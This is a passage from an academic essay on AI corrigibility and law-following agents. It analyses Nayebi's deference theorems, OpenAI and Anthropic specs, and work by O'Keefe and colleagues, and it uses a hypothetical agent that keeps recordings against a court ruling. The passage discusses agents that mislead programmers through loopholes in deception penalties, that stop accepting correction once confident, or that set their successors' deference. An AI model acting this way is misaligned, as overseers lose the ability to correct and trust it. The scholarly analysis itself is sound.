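Nayebi also proves that an AI can be corrigible without being beneficial, or the reverse. To show that this AI does no harm on average, Nayebi has to assume that the human switches it off whenever her information suggests that letting it go ahead would be worse than switching it off, and that leaving it off from the start would do no expected harm. The AI defers whether or not the human is a good judge, but people have reason to build it only if she is a fairly good one.

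A further theorem covers many rounds, AIs that create other AIs, and goals that the AI has learned with small errors. Its conditions are much harder to meet. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor, each of three safety margins has to exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5).$$

The smallest margin is less than $\alpha_4$, while the sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$, so $\gamma$ has to be below 1/9. An agent that values the next round at less than a ninth of the present one can hardly plan ahead. The theorem's guarantee of a net benefit is weaker still, because it requires the task to be worth the maximum, $B$, even in the worst case, and then allows for no error. So the one-round result holds within its model, but we can conclude little from the extension about agents that work on long projects.

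Soares and colleagues had already objected to adding penalties to an agent's goals. An agent penalized for deception may still want its programmers to believe something false, and will look for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. An agent that needed approval to keep recordings might keep transcripts instead. Nayebi's ordering prevents other goals from outweighing the penalties, but it can't ensure that the penalties cover everything they should. Nayebi acknowledges that the remaining risk depends on how well developers can train and evaluate each goal, which is a large part of the original problem.

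The agent in this game defers to the company rather than to a court. If the company wants the recordings, it will approve keeping them, and the agent will ignore the ruling while deferring perfectly to the company. A designer who wanted the agent to follow courts would have to add that as another goal and decide whether to rank it above deference to the company. If it ranked lower, the agent would still follow the company whenever the company and the court disagreed.

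### Documents that developers write

AI companies also use written principles in training to try to shape their models' behavior. Kolt and colleagues report that a 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires models to comply with applicable law and uses a "chain of command" to rank the rules they must follow. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. It gave little guidance on what to do when its principles conflicted, which Anthropic tried to address in its 2026 revision.

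A chain of command resembles Nayebi's ordering, but a model has to learn it from training and interpret it in unfamiliar situations, so nothing guarantees that the higher rules will take precedence. An instruction to obey the law also doesn't settle what the agent should do about the recordings. If the agent is sure that the statute permits them, it can keep them and believe it is following the instruction.

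The reasons a developer gives for accepting correction could matter too. If a model learns to accept correction because its values might be wrong, its deference still depends on evidence. Once it became certain of its values, it could conclude that the reason no longer applied. But if it learns to accept correction because people can't yet tell whether its values are right, its certainty doesn't affect the reason, even if that certainty is justified.

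### Whose reading of the law?

O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents should refuse to break important laws even when their principals want them to, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for their principals, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. A law-following agent would avoid breaking the law even if nobody could punish it for doing so. O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that the agent must sincerely accept the law, since designers can make it act like someone who does.

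An agent of this kind might still keep the recordings if it thought the court was wrong about the law, though not just because it thought nobody would sue. O'Keefe and colleagues consider whether a law-following agent should rely on its own legal judgment or predict what a court would decide, and they leave the question open. An agent that trusted its own judgment might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and threaten the stability of the legal system by acting on them. An agent that relied on prediction would follow the courts' view of the law, but prediction is hard to apply to the many rules for government officials that are unlikely ever to come before a judge.

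The agent's predictions would also need limits. O'Keefe and colleagues don't want it to count on bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a presidential pardon. They compare its task to that of federal judges who must apply state law when the state's own decisions are inconclusive. These judges estimate how the state's highest court would rule, and they aren't supposed to consider whether one of its members takes bribes.

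The choice of court matters a great deal for the recordings. Suppose the agent is still 99% sure of its own reading after taking the ruling into account, and the original payoffs depend on the interpretation its designers tell it to use. The trial judge has to follow the appeals court, so the company would win before that judge only 3% of the time. Suppose the US Supreme Court, which doesn't have to follow the appeals court, reads such statutes correctly 90% of the time, independently of the agent.

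| Interpretation the agent uses | Probability that keeping counts as lawful | Value of keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 99% | +0.94 |
| The trial court's | 3% | −4.82 |
| The Supreme Court's, if it took the case | 89% | +0.35 |

An agent that predicts the Supreme Court's decision relies on its own reading of the law, so it defers less to the appeals court as it grows more confident in that reading. If it predicts the trial court's decision instead, its confidence doesn't affect its deference. Telling a law-following agent to predict "the courts" therefore isn't enough to make its deference stable.

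Other work on the subject doesn't settle whose interpretation an agent should use. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) suggests that an agent might judge legality by predicting court decisions, but adds that prediction is "not the whole picture" because explanations also matter in law. It leaves open whether an agent should follow a statute's text or its purpose. Kolt and colleagues also leave the method of interpretation to designers, but they worry that AI systems that never contested an established interpretation would create new and perhaps harder problems.

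Complete deference to courts would also give individual judges a lot of power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine that one trial judge could change how every law-following agent interprets a law. If the judge were wrong, every company with such an agent would make the same mistake, as if they all used copies of one overconfident agent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest having randomly chosen panels of judges hear these disputes first. That would make some mistakes less likely, but any that remained would still spread to every agent.

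The agent's employer may also have some authority to interpret the law. The US president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law requiring government agents to refuse illegal orders would interfere with that power. They also doubt that agents should obey every law perfectly, since legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. Kolt and colleagues think a well-aligned AI would not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, but they warn that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could eventually erode the rule of law.

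### Can an evidentialist endorse such a design?

Someone who shares Hurd's view thinks the court's ruling gives the agent no new reason to delete the recordings, but she can still consistently build an agent that deletes them because of the ruling. An electrician can install a fuse that cuts the power at 15 amps without believing that every stronger current is dangerous. It is enough that the fuse can't distinguish dangerous currents from safe ones. A developer who can't verify an agent's legal judgment is in a similar position, and she chooses the design for ordinary reasons about its likely results.

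The agent doesn't need to believe anything false about courts either, so the design avoids Neth's objection to making a robot treat a human as infallible. It can delete the recordings while still thinking the court probably made a mistake.

The comparison with a fuse is harder to defend if the agent really has reasons of its own. On Hurd's account, the agent would then sometimes act irrationally because the developer deliberately designed it to. The developer would also share responsibility for predictable harm, such as people being refused disability benefits they are entitled to. An evidentialist could accept this where mistaken compliance does little damage, as with the recordings, but would have trouble defending the same design for every ruling.

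Her support for the design also depends on evidence. If tests showed that the agent's overrides were reliable, she would have reason to allow some of them, but until then the agent's growing confidence would change nothing.

This requires the developer and the agent to be separate. If the agent designed its own successor and decided how much that successor should defer, the agent's confidence in its own judgment could again determine when deference ended. Nayebi's many-round design addresses this by requiring any AI that the agent creates to inherit the agent's goals unchanged. An evidentialist would want the same restriction, but would want people to keep the power to lift it.
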